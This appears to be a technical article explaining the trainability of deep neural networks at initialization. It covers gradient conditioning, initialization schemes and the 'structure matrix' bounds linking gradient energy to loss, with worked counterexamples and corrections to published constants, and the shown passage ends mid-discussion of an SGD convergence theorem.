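# Trainability of deep networks at initialization: the structure matrix, gradient size and optimization success

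## Random initialization, gradient descent and what "trainable" means

A deep neural network has many layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Training starts from random weights. The standard method, gradient descent, changes them in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers on a set of training examples. The error on those examples often falls nearly to zero, but sometimes it hardly changes or grows without limit. A network is trainable from a given kind of random start if gradient descent reaches low error on the training examples in a practical number of steps.

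A network's random initial weights determine how strongly its outputs respond to small changes in the inputs and weights. Researchers collect these responses in matrices and examine the eigenvalues for signs of whether training will work. The eigenvalues are relevant because of how gradient descent behaves when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others.

### The network, its loss and its gradient

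Take a network with $L$ layers. Write $z^0 = x$ for the input vector, and for each layer $l$ compute

$$h^l = W^l z^{l-1}, \qquad z^l = \phi(h^l).$$

The output $f(x) = h^L$ is a vector of $d$ numbers. The activation function $\phi$ acts on each number separately. Common choices are tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is feedforward: the signal runs from input to output without loops. The number of units in a hidden layer is its width $N$, and the entries of all the weight matrices together form one parameter vector $\theta$ with $P$ entries. $P$ gets large quickly. With 64 inputs, two hidden layers of width 256 and 64 outputs, it is already 98,304. (Practical layers usually add a constant vector, the bias, which these formulas leave out.)

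The training loss $F(\theta)$ is the network's error averaged over the $n$ training examples. For a target vector $y$, the squared-error loss of one example is $\tfrac12\|f(x)-y\|^2$. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which turns the outputs into probabilities $p_k = \exp(f_k)/\sum_j \exp(f_j)$ and takes $-\log p$ of the correct class. The derivative of either loss with respect to the outputs is the prediction error $e$, which is $f(x)-y$ for squared error and $p-y$ for cross-entropy, where $y$ is now 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The choice of loss still affects training. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, plotted both losses against two weights of a small tanh network and found more severe plateaus, regions where the loss is nearly flat, under squared error.

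Gradient descent repeats the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla F(\theta_t),$$

where the gradient $\nabla F$ points in the direction of steepest increase and $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the full gradient with that of one randomly chosen example or a small batch, which is cheaper and noisier.

For one example with loss $\ell$, the chain rule gives the gradient for layer $l$ as

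$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W^l} = \left(W^L D^{L-1} W^{L-1} \cdots W^{l+1} D^l\right)^{\top} e\,(z^{l-1})^{\top},$$

where $D^l$ is the diagonal matrix of the derivatives $\phi'(h^l)$. Backpropagation evaluates this product by starting from $e$ at the output and multiplying by one layer's matrices at a time on the way back. Sun (2019), in *Optimization for deep learning*, points out that computing each layer's gradient separately would take a number of matrix multiplications that grows with $L^2$; backpropagation reuses the earlier products and needs a number that grows with $L$.

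The formula also shows why the weights have to start out random. If they all start at zero, the gradient vanishes for every layer below the top, because the product contains $W^L = 0$. The top layer's gradient contains $z^{L-1}$, which is $\phi(0) = 0$ for tanh and ReLU, so it vanishes too and the weights never change. Giving every weight the same nonzero value doesn't help much, because the units in a layer then receive identical updates and stay identical. Every deep-learning framework therefore defaults to small random values, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes.

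The size of the initial weights must be chosen carefully because the gradient is a product over layers. Sun illustrates this by replacing each matrix with a single number and dropping the activation function, which leaves the loss $\tfrac12(w_1 w_2\cdots w_L - 1)^2$. The gradient for one weight is the error times the product of all the other weights. With 30 layers, that product is about $2\times10^{-9}$ if every weight is 1/2 and about $5\times10^{8}$ if every weight is 2.

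### Eigenvalues, singular values and the condition number

An eigenvector of a square matrix $M$ is a direction that $M$ only rescales, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor: $Mv = \lambda v$. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $M$ sends $(1,1)$ to $(3,3)$ and leaves $(1,-1)$ where it is, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, which is 3 here. A condition number of 1 would mean $M$ stretches all directions equally.

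Eigenvalues can mislead when a matrix is not symmetric, and a matrix that is not square has none. Singular values fill the gap. For a square matrix $B$ they are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $BB^\top$, and the largest and smallest of them are the greatest and least factors by which $B$ can change a vector's length. The matrix

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

has 1 as its only eigenvalue, which might suggest that it leaves lengths alone. Its singular values are about 1.62 and 0.62, so some vectors come out 62% longer and others 38% shorter. The matrices in a backpropagated product are generally not symmetric, which is why work on them deals in singular values. The word "spectrum" covers the whole set of either.

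### A loss with curvatures 1 and 100

Consider a loss with two parameters:

$$F(a,b) = \tfrac12\left(a^2 + 100\,b^2\right).$$

Its second derivatives, or curvatures, are 1 along $a$ and 100 along $b$. One step of gradient descent multiplies $a$ by $1-\eta$ and $b$ by $1-100\eta$. For $b$ to shrink, $1-100\eta$ must lie between −1 and 1, so the step size $\eta$ must stay below 2/100. The steep direction $b$ therefore limits the step size for the shallow direction $a$ too.

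| Step size $\eta$ | Factor per step on $a$ | Factor per step on $b$ | Steps to shrink $a$ 100-fold | Steps to shrink $b$ 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.9 | 4,603 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 459 | 1 |
| 2/101 ≈ 0.0198 | 0.980 | −0.980 | 231 | 231 |
| 0.021 | 0.979 | −1.1 | 217 | never; $b$ grows |

At small step sizes, the slow direction takes about a hundred times as many steps as the fast one, and this ratio is the condition number. A larger step narrows the difference only by making $b$ overshoot and oscillate. *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) solves the general quadratic in the same way. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. With condition number $\kappa$ and the best possible step size, each step multiplies the distance along the slowest directions by $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$,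 or 99/101 here. Momentum, which adds a decaying memory of past gradients to each step, replaces $\kappa$ with its square root and lowers the factor to 9/11. That cuts the number of steps about tenfold, but a badly conditioned problem remains slower than a well-conditioned one.

Even here, the effect of the slow direction depends not only on the spectrum but also on how low the loss has to go and how much of the initial error lies along that direction. From $a=b=1$ with a step size of 0.01, the first step reduces the loss from 50.5 to 0.49, but removing the remaining one percent takes hundreds more steps. A start with $a=0$ has no error along the slow direction, so it avoids this delay. A network's loss is not quadratic, but a quadratic usually approximates it well near any given point, and the same tension between steep and shallow directions appears there.

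### Trainability, expressivity and generalization

*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines expressivity as the existence of a parameter vector that fits the given dataset exactly, and stresses that this does not ensure trainability. For example, a network may be able to represent the answer, but if its weights all start at zero, they never leave that point. In Sun's chain of single weights, setting every weight to 1 gives a perfect fit, but Sun cites a proof that gradient descent with a constant step size needs a number of steps exponential in $L$ when every weight starts near −1. Deep linear networks, which have no activation function, separate expressivity from trainability clearly. *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that extra depth changes only their optimization landscape,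 not what they can express.

Generalization is performance on data outside the training set. Large networks can reach low training loss on randomly assigned labels, where there is nothing to learn that applies to new examples. Such a network is fully trainable by the definition used here. A measurement at initialization that predicts low training loss may therefore give no information about test accuracy, and a good test score is at best indirect evidence about trainability.

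### From vanishing gradients to variance-preserving starts

Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 thesis identified the vanishing-gradient problem, in which repeated multiplication can shrink the gradient exponentially as it passes back through a network. Researchers encountered it in the early 1990s in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step. By 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues were recommending random weights with variance 1 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. Deep feedforward networks still trained poorly from random weights, so from 2006 researchers pre-trained them, often one layer at a time. In 2010 Glorot and Bengio investigated why plain random initialization worked poorly. They found that the usual scaling made gradients shrink from layer to layer, and proposed one that keeps the variance of both activations and gradients roughly constant, now known as Xavier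 initialization. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, adapted the idea to ReLU, which discards about half the signal, by doubling the variance of the weights. Their 30-layer network converged with the new initialization but stalled completely with Xavier's, although the architecture, and so its expressivity, was the same. At 22 layers both initializations worked. *Introduction to Computer Vision* still recommends He's for ReLU networks and Xavier's for tanh.

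### The puzzle

What theory says about gradient descent in general is much weaker than what practitioners see. Suppose the gradient never changes faster than some constant $\beta$ times the distance moved (in the quadratic above, $\beta = 100$). Then for any step size below $2/\beta$,

$$F(\theta_{t+1}) \le F(\theta_t) - \eta\left(1-\tfrac{\eta\beta}{2}\right)\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2.$$

The loss cannot fall below zero, so the decreases cannot add up to more than the initial loss, and the gradient must shrink towards zero. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents such a guarantee for non-convex losses, those with no single bowl shape, with step sizes up to $1/\beta$. The inequality doesn't limit how high the loss may be where the gradient vanishes, so the all-zero start satisfies it because the gradient there is already zero.

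Even this guarantee may not hold for deep networks, because no single $\beta$ holds over their whole parameter space, as Sun points out. Newer theorems drop some of the assumptions. *Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks* (2026) proves, for squared error and any starting weights, that gradient flow (the limit of infinitely small steps) converges to a critical point in the networks it studies. This means only that the gradient is zero there, not that the loss is low. In *Conjugate Learning Theory*, Qi (2026) calls the gap between such guarantees and success in practice the trainability puzzle, and proposes to close it with the structure matrix, which links gradient size to the loss.

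*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) observes that the pathologies of non-convex optimization are often milder in deep learning than worst-case theory suggests, and gives the common explanation that bad local minima are rare in high dimensions. But training failures are easy to produce. In *Representations Have Trajectories*, Gowda and Mittal (2026) trained 4,084 small networks to reproduce a linear map from 32 examples, varying depth, activation function, initialization and optimizer. Only about 30% reached a training loss below 0.001, and 41% reached a loss below 0.05. In 1,106 of the runs, at least one layer was stuck in a nearly rank-one state, with its activity vectors for all the examples lying almost along a single line. Only 0.9% of those runs succeeded, and most were already in that state at the first logged epoch.

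This suggests that initialization matters, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, Gowda and Mittal sort runs partly by their final state. They don't count a network that escaped the collapse as stuck, so the 0.9% is not a prediction from initialization. Second, the optimizer also had a very large effect. After adjusting for the other recorded factors, the odds of success with plain SGD were less than a hundredth of those with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter.

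Across three seeds of a 2,268-configuration grid, the share of stuck runs stayed between 41% and 43%, which suggests that the settings matter more than the seed. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, reports a counterexample at larger scale. Eight runs of a 12-layer language model with the GPT-2 small architecture differed only in the initial weights and the order of the data. Five ended with a perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token) between 19.0 and 19.7 on held-out text, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. These perplexities reflect held-out loss rather than training loss, but each run made only one pass over its data, so the two losses should be close. Because the initial weights and the data order changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

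Measurements at initialization probably can't separate success from failure with perfect sharpness. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a tiny network with one hidden layer of 16 units over fine grids of settings, and found a fractal boundary between runs that converged and runs that diverged. One grid varied the mean of the initial weights along with the learning rate. To count as converged, a run only had to have its last 20 losses average below its starting loss, according to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025). That paper extends the work to decoder-only transformers and finds fractal-like boundaries there too. No smooth formula in the initial settings can match a fractal boundary exactly, but one may still correctly classify runs that lie well away from it.

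## The structure matrix and how it links gradient size to loss

A small gradient can mean that a network has nearly fitted an example, or that its outputs barely respond to its parameters, however wrong those outputs are. The structure matrix helps distinguish these cases for each training example.

For an input $x$, collect the derivatives of the $d$ outputs with respect to all $P$ parameters in a $d$-by-$P$ matrix $J$, the parameter Jacobian. The structure matrix is

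$$A_x = JJ^\top.$$

Row $i$ of $J$ is the gradient of output $i$, so entry $(i,j)$ of $A_x$ is the inner product of the gradients of outputs $i$ and $j$. The diagonal holds the squared lengths of these gradients. $A_x$ is symmetric, its eigenvalues are nonnegative, and their square roots are the singular values of $J$. $A_x$ depends on the input and the current parameters but not on the label. It has one row and one column per output, so a ten-class classifier with a billion parameters has a 10-by-10 structure matrix.

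### Two bounds from the chain rule

The loss of one example depends on the parameters only through the outputs, so the chain rule gives its gradient as $J^\top e$, where $e$ is the prediction error. Its squared length is

$$\|\nabla \ell\|^2 = (J^\top e)^\top (J^\top e) = e^\top A_x\, e.$$

Qi, Gong and Li (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Optimization Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, build their theory on this identity. Write $e$ as a sum of components $c_k$ along the eigenvectors of $A_x$. Then $e^\top A_x e = \sum_k \lambda_k c_k^2$, which lies between $\lambda_{\min}\|e\|^2$ and $\lambda_{\max}\|e\|^2$. For squared error, $\|e\|^2 = 2\ell$, and so

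$$\frac{\|\nabla \ell\|^2}{2\lambda_{\max}} \;\le\; \ell \;\le\; \frac{\|\nabla \ell\|^2}{2\lambda_{\min}}.$$

These bounds follow from exact algebra and require no assumption about width, random weights or the shape of the loss surface. The upper bound does require $\lambda_{\min} > 0$, in which case an example with zero gradient has zero loss. When $\lambda_{\min}=0$, the error can lie in a direction that no small parameter change affects, which makes the gradient zero even though the loss is positive.

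Take two outputs with $\lambda_{\max}=4$ and $\lambda_{\min}=0.01$:

$$A_x = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 0 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Error $e$ | Loss | Squared gradient | Losses the bounds allow for that gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.005 to 2 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.0000125 to 0.005 |
| (0.0707, 0.0707) | 0.005 | 0.02005 | 0.0025 to 1.0 |

An error of 0.1 along either axis gives the same loss, but the squared gradients differ by a factor of 400, the condition number. In the last row, the second output accounts for half the loss but only 0.25% of the squared gradient.

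The same eigenvalues set the speed of learning on this example. A gradient step with step size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta J^\top e$ and therefore the outputs by about $-\eta A_x e$. Under squared error, the step multiplies the first error by about $1-4\eta$ and the second by about $1-0.01\eta$, as in the quadratic with two curvatures. The resemblance is exact when $e=0$, because the matrix of second derivatives is then $J^\top J$, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $A_x$. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, February 2026) extends this link between $\lambda_{\max}(A_x)$ and the largest curvature to a wider family of losses.

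The bounds control the loss through the gradient energy, which is the squared gradient length of a single example, averaged over examples. Full-batch gradient descent follows the averaged gradient, which can be zero even where the gradient energy is positive. Suppose a model has one parameter and always outputs its value, and two examples have targets 1 and −1. When the parameter is zero, the two gradients are −1 and 1. They cancel, so gradient descent stops, but the gradient energy is 1 and the average loss is ½.

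Qi's February paper also replaces each example's eigenvalues with the most extreme ones in the dataset. Qi's August paper, *Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality* (2026), keeps each example's eigenvalues inside the average, which can give a far tighter bound. Suppose 100 examples each have a squared gradient of 0.02, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is 1 for 99 of them and 0.001 for the other. The February bound on the average squared-error loss is 10, while the August bound is 0.11.

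### Cross-entropy and the smallest predicted probability

The identity $\|\nabla\ell\|^2 = e^\top A_x e$ also holds for cross-entropy, with $e = p - y$, but the relation between $\ell$ and $\|e\|^2$ changes. The February and August papers print different constants for this relation, and a direct derivation resolves the discrepancy.

Let $c$ be the correct class and $q = 1-p_c$ the probability that the network puts on wrong classes. The loss is $-\log(1-q)$, with natural logarithms. Entry $c$ of the error is $-q$, and the other entries are the wrong-class probabilities, which add up to $q$. Their squares add up to at most $q^2$, so $\|e\|^2 \le 2q^2$. Since $q\le 1$,

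$$\ell = q + \tfrac{q^2}{2} + \cdots \;\ge\; \tfrac32 q^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac34\|e\|^2.$$

For the upper bound, use $\log t \le t-1$ with $t = 1/p_c$:

$$\ell \;\le\; \frac{1-p_c}{p_c} \;=\; \sum_k \frac{e_k^2}{p_k} \;\le\; \frac{\|e\|^2}{p_{\min}},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest predicted probability of any class. The middle equality holds because the correct class contributes $q^2/p_c$ and the wrong classes contribute $q$ in total. Combining both steps with the eigenvalue bounds gives

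$$\frac{3}{4}\,\frac{\|\nabla\ell\|^2}{\lambda_{\max}} \;\le\; \ell \;\le\; \frac{\|\nabla\ell\|^2}{p_{\min}\,\lambda_{\min}}.$$

The February paper has the same upper bound and a lower-bound constant of $1/(2\ln 2)\approx 0.72$, which is slightly weaker than ¾ but valid. (The best possible constant is about 1.23.) The August paper has $1/(8\ln2)\approx 0.18$ for the lower bound, which is still true, and $1/(4p_{\min})$ for the upper bound, which is false. The error is in the appendix, where the proof uses convex conjugates to turn bounds on one function into bounds on its dual. The conjugate of $a\|v\|^2$ is $\|v\|^2/(4a)$, but Qi leaves out the 4 at one step. Restoring it gives the February paper's constants.

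The failure shows up in the simplest case, two classes with $A_x$ equal to the identity matrix:

| Probability of correct class | Loss | Squared gradient | February upper bound | August upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 1.996 | 1,996 | 499 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.00100 | 0.000002 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |

Some factor like $p_{\min}$ is unavoidable because no fixed constant bounds the ratio of the loss to the squared error. When a prediction is confidently wrong, the loss can be arbitrarily large, while the length of $e$ never exceeds $\sqrt2$. When the network is nearly right, the loss shrinks like $q$ and the squared error like $q^2$, so their ratio again has no upper limit.

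However, the bound is loose. If a network initially gives all $d$ classes equal probability, the loss is $\log d$, but with $A_x$ equal to the identity the upper bound is $d-1$. For ten classes, the bound is 9 and the loss is 2.3. For a language model choosing among 50,000 tokens, the bound is 49,999 and the loss is 10.8.

With cross-entropy, the entries of $p-y$ always add up to zero, because adding the same amount to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged. The bound therefore still holds if we replace $\lambda_{\min}$ with the smallest value of $v^\top A_x v$ over unit vectors $v$ whose entries add up to zero. This value is still positive when the structure matrix is singular only along $(1,1,\dots,1)$, so the bound remains informative in that case.

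### Adding up the layers

For a fully connected network, $A_x$ has an explicit formula. With the biases restored, $h^l = W^l z^{l-1} + b^l$, and $J_l$ denotes the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to $h^l$.

The weight $W^l_{ij}$ affects the output only through $h^l_i$, which changes at rate $z^{l-1}_j$ as the weight changes. Its column in the parameter Jacobian is therefore $z^{l-1}_j$ times column $i$ of $J_l$. The column for the bias $b^l_i$ is column $i$ of $J_l$ itself. The product $JJ^\top$ is the sum, over all parameters, of each column times its own transpose. Adding these up within a layer turns the activities into $\|z^{l-1}\|^2$ and the biases into 1, so that

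$$A_x = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\|z^{l-1}\|^2+1\right) J_l J_l^\top.$$

Each layer thus contributes the squared activity entering it, plus one, times a matrix that records how strongly the output responds to that layer.

The top layer is special. Its $h^L$ is the output, so $J_L$ is the identity matrix, and the layer contributes $\|z^{L-1}\|^2+1$ to every eigenvalue. The other layers can only add to this. A network with a trainable linear output layer and a bias therefore has

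$$\lambda_{\min}(A_x) \;\ge\; \|z^{L-1}\|^2 + 1 \;\ge\; 1,$$

however deep it is and whatever its weights.

This contradicts part of the account in both 2026 papers. Qi argues in February that the eigenvalues of $A_x$ approach zero as a plain network gets deeper, because the chain rule multiplies many small matrices together, and makes a similar argument in August. The multiplication does shrink $J_l$ for the lower layers, but $J_L$ contains no product. The earlier measurements fit the floor better. When Qi and colleagues made plain networks deeper, the logarithms of both extreme eigenvalues approached zero at initialization, so the eigenvalues themselves approached 1.

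An idealized calculation shows how much the floor can hide. Take 30 ReLU layers of width 256, an input of squared length 256, and biases that start at zero. With He's initialization, both the squared activity and the squared length of each row of $J_l$ stay constant from layer to layer on average. With Xavier's, each layer halves both. The average diagonal entry of $A_x$ is then:

| Initialization | From weights | From biases | Total |
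|---|---|---|---|
| He | 7,680 | 30 | 7,710 |
| Xavier | 0.000014 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Under Xavier's initialization, the weights contribute almost nothing, and the output biases alone supply half of the total. He's real network stalled at this depth with the same initialization, so a network can have a healthy $\lambda_{\min}$ and still hardly train.

The lower bound depends on the output layer. Without an output bias, it drops to $\|z^{L-1}\|^2$, which vanishes if the signal shrinks to zero before reaching the output layer. The bound disappears if the output layer is frozen, and it can also fail if an activation function follows the last layer. Some theoretical work divides each layer's sum by $\sqrt{N}$, which divides the activity term $\|z^{L-1}\|^2$ by $N$.

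### Does adding parameters even out the eigenvalues?

Qi's papers give a reason to expect large networks to have well-conditioned structure matrices. Suppose the gradients of the $d$ outputs are independent random vectors, each uniform over a ball of radius $\epsilon$ in $P$ dimensions. When $P$ is large, nearly all such vectors have length close to $\epsilon$, and any two are nearly perpendicular. $A_x$ is then close to $\epsilon^2$ times the identity matrix.

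To make this precise, set

$$\eta_P = \sqrt{\frac{6\log d}{P-1}}, \qquad \zeta = 1-\frac{2\log d}{P}.$$

With probability at least $1-O(1/d)$, every diagonal entry of $A_x/\epsilon^2$ lies between $\zeta^2$ and 1, and every off-diagonal entry is at most $\eta_P$ in size. Gershgorin's circle theorem places each eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix near some diagonal entry, no further away than the sum of the off-diagonal sizes in that row. This yields the bound in Qi's August paper:

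$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}} \;\le\; \frac{\zeta^2 + d\,\eta_P}{\zeta^2 - d\,\eta_P}.$$

With 10 outputs and a million parameters, the bound is about 1.08. With 50,000 outputs and a billion parameters, $d\,\eta_P$ is about 12.7, so the denominator is negative and the bound gives no information. The bound needs roughly $6d^2\log d$ parameters to be informative, which is about 160 billion for 50,000 outputs. Even a 1,000-class image classifier with 25 million parameters has too few. When $d$ is small enough for a tight bound, the probability guarantee is weak. For $d=10$, the chance of failure is some unspecified constant times one tenth.

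The March 2025 version looks stronger than it is. Qi and colleagues correctly note that $\lambda_{\min}$ is no larger than any diagonal entry. They then take a lower bound on the diagonal entries to be a lower bound on $\lambda_{\min}$, which doesn't follow. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

has ones on its diagonal and a smallest eigenvalue of 0.1. Their result, which Qi repeats in February 2026, puts the condition number for 50,000 outputs and a billion parameters at no more than about 26. The argument does not support that number. For 10 outputs and a million parameters, the faulty bound is 1.07, so the error hardly matters there.

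The failure at large $d$ comes from the proof technique, since Gershgorin's theorem assumes that all the off-diagonal entries in a row conspire. If the gradients really were independent, standard random-matrix theory (the Marchenko–Pastur law) would put the condition number near

$$\left(\frac{1+\sqrt{d/P}}{1-\sqrt{d/P}}\right)^2,$$

or about 1.03 for 50,000 outputs and a billion parameters. The weak point is the independence assumption.

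The layer formula shows why. In a hidden layer, the gradient of output $i$ with respect to the weights is row $i$ of $J_l$ combined with the activity vector $z^{l-1}$. All outputs share this activity vector, so the angle between two outputs' gradients in that layer depends only on two rows of $N$ numbers each, although the layer has about $N^2$ weights. For random rows, the cosine of the angle is typically of order $1/\sqrt N$, or about 0.06 at width 256. Independent vectors in two million dimensions, roughly the parameter count of the 30-layer network above, would have a typical cosine of 0.0007. The gradients are exactly perpendicular only in the output layer. Adding layers of the same width raises $P$ but does not make the outputs' gradients more independent, so $P$ is probably the wrong quantity to count.

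Qi and colleagues treat the assumption as a simplification. They report that it generally seems to hold in large models just after random initialization but may fail early in training, and that skip connections can invalidate it. Part of their evidence is that the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues closes as plain networks get deeper, which they attribute to the growing number of parameters. A simpler explanation follows from the layer formula. As the signal dies out, the hidden layers' contributions vanish, leaving only the output layer's multiple of the identity matrix.

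### From "structural matrix" to "structure matrix"

The structure matrix is a diagonal block of the neural tangent kernel, a larger matrix that covers the whole training set and was introduced in 2018. The name "structure matrix" came later, from a series of papers by Binchuan Qi, the first ones written with Wei Gong and Li Li.

The series began in October 2024 with *Extended convexity and smoothness and their applications in deep learning*. As Qi later summarized it, that paper replaced the quadratic functions in the classical definitions of convexity and smoothness with other powers of a vector's length, and used them to prove trainability for convex, differentiable losses. The March 2025 paper calls $A_x$ the "structural matrix", although "structure matrix" slips in once during a proof. It bounds the squared distance between predicted and target probabilities, not the loss itself. It also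 introduces a "structural error",

$$S = \alpha\log\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}} - \beta\log\lambda_{\min} - \gamma\log\lambda_{\max},$$

with positive weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that Qi and colleagues leave open. Because the weights are free, the structural error cannot rank networks on its own. Raising $\lambda_{\max}$ increases it if $\alpha$ exceeds $\gamma$ and decreases it if $\gamma$ exceeds $\alpha$.

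By February 2026, Qi, now the sole author, had settled on the name "structure matrix", replaced the structural error with the extreme eigenvalues themselves, and extended the bounds to the loss. Qi also renamed the 2025 paper's "gradient norm", which was already squared, to "gradient energy". The August paper keeps both names but defines gradient energy more broadly, as the average of a convex function of the gradient's length, where the function is chosen to suit the smoothness of the loss. The squared length (up to a constant factor) is the classical special case. In that paper, Qi also arranges the Jacobian with parameters as rows, so the definition reads $J^\top J$, but the matrix is the same.

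## Does a well-conditioned structure matrix make training succeed?

The eigenvalue bounds relate an example's loss to its gradient at one moment. To explain why training works, something has to be said about what happens from one step to the next. Between March 2025 and August 2026, Qi and co-workers, and later Qi alone, built such an explanation on three premises:

1. The loss lies between two multiples of the gradient energy, and the extreme eigenvalues of the structure matrices set those multiples.
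2. SGD lowers the gradient energy.
3. Architecture and random initialization keep the eigenvalues away from zero.

If all three hold, SGD must reduce the loss. The claims based on them have become more qualified over time. In 2025, Qi and colleagues wrote that the problem's "global optimum is equivalent to its stationary points", normally meaning points where the gradient of the training loss is zero. In February 2026, Qi made the claim for points where the gradient energy is zero, provided that every structure matrix has only positive eigenvalues. In August, Qi added a term for error that no optimizer can remove.

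### The bounds hold for failed networks too

The bounds follow from the chain rule, so they hold for any parameters, whether they are random, trained or at a point where training has stalled. The February claim follows from the upper bound, so it is also correct.

But when the structure matrix is well conditioned, low gradient energy is almost the same thing as low loss. Suppose all its eigenvalues lie between 1 and 10. The squared-error loss then lies between 1/20 and 1/2 of the gradient energy. If the gradient energy falls a thousandfold, the loss falls at least a hundredfold, and the same is true with the two swapped. Explaining why SGD reaches low gradient energy is therefore about as hard as explaining why it reaches low loss, and most of the explanation has to come from the claim that SGD lowers the gradient energy.

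### A local minimum with ideal structure matrices

Take a model with one parameter $t$ and two training examples. Its outputs are

$$f_1 = t, \qquad f_2 = t - 2t^3,$$

and the targets are 1 and −1. The squared-error loss, averaged over the two examples, is

$$F(t) = \tfrac14\left[(t-1)^2 + (t-2t^3+1)^2\right].$$

At $t=1$ the outputs are 1 and −1, a perfect fit. At $t=0$ both outputs are 0 and the loss is 0.5. The derivative factors as

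$$F'(t) = t\,(t-1)\,(6t^3+6t^2+2t-1),$$

and the cubic has one real root, near 0.255. The second derivative at $t=0$ is 1, so $t=0$ is a local minimum, and the root of the cubic is a local maximum. With small enough steps, gradient descent ends at $t=0$ from every start below 0.255 and at $t=1$ from every start above it. If the initial $t$ comes from a standard normal distribution, about 60% of runs fail.

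Each structure matrix here is a single number, the squared derivative of the output. It is 1 for the first example and $(1-6t^2)^2$ for the second.

| $t$ | Loss | Averaged gradient | Gradient energy | Structure matrices | Gradient descent from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | stays (local minimum) |
| 0.255 | 0.512 | 0 | 0.555 | 1 and 0.37 | stays only if undisturbed |
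| 0.408 | 0.492 | −0.296 | 0.175 | 1 and 0 | reaches $t=1$ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 25 | stays (perfect fit) |

When training starts at $t=0$, both structure matrices equal 1, so their condition numbers are as good as possible and the loss bounds hold with equality. Gradient descent still doesn't move, because the two examples' gradients, −1 and 1, cancel. When training starts at $t=0.408$, the second structure matrix is zero, so the upper bound is uninformative for that example, yet gradient descent reaches a perfect fit.

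This refutes the 2025 claim if "stationary points" has its usual meaning. It doesn't refute the February claim, since the gradient energy at $t=0$ is 1. The problem is that both examples depend on the same parameter and pull it in opposite directions. A structure matrix describes only one example, so it cannot capture this conflict. The neural tangent kernel can, because it also covers pairs of examples.

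A deep classifier can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose the signal has faded so much that the last hidden layer has the same activity for every input, and the network gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1. The cross-entropy is 2.3 and each error has squared length 0.9. With an output bias, every eigenvalue of every structure matrix is at least 1, so the gradient energy is at least 0.9. But the errors average to zero across the classes, so the averaged gradient of the whole output layer is exactly zero. Progress must come from the layers below, whose contributions to the eigenvalues may be tiny. The 30-layer network that stalled for He and colleagues was probably close to this state.

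### Two possible replies: capacity and noise

Qi's August paper attributes some leftover gradient energy to limited model capacity. It defines the model capacity risk for batches of $m$ examples as the average lowest loss the model can reach on such a batch, minus the average lowest loss it can reach on a single example. This risk is zero for $m=1$ and never decreases as $m$ grows.

The capacity term explains the failure of the simpler model, which outputs $t$ for both examples. That model can fit either example alone but not both, and its capacity risk for the pair is 0.5. The capacity term cannot explain the failure of the model with $f_2 = t-2t^3$. Its capacity risk is zero because $t=1$ fits both examples, but gradient descent still stops at a loss of 0.5.

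A better reply is that SGD is noisy. If it picks one of the two examples at random at each step, it never stays at $t=0$, because either example's gradient moves $t$ by the step size $\eta$. It can stay at $t=1$, where both gradients are zero. The noise eventually pushes $t$ over the barrier, which is only 0.012 higher than the local minimum. Kramers' formula, a standard estimate of escape times, gives several thousand steps for $\eta = 0.01$ and more than $10^{15}$ for $\eta = 0.001$. Positive gradient energy therefore keeps SGD moving, but whether it escapes in a practical number of steps depends on the barrier and the step size, neither of which is determined by the structure matrices at $t=0$.

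### What the SGD theorem guarantees

The February paper has a convergence theorem for gradient energy. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $m$ the batch size, and $\beta$ the largest curvature that any single example's loss has anywhere. With step size $1/(2\beta)$, SGD reaches

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_B\|^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon^2 + \frac{4\beta\,(n-m)}{m}\,M$$

within a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $g_B$ is the gradient of the batch loss. (The proof establishes this for the best step so far, not necessarily the last one.) $M$ is the gradient correlation factor: the largest change, up or down, that any single step causes in the average loss of the examples outside the batch.

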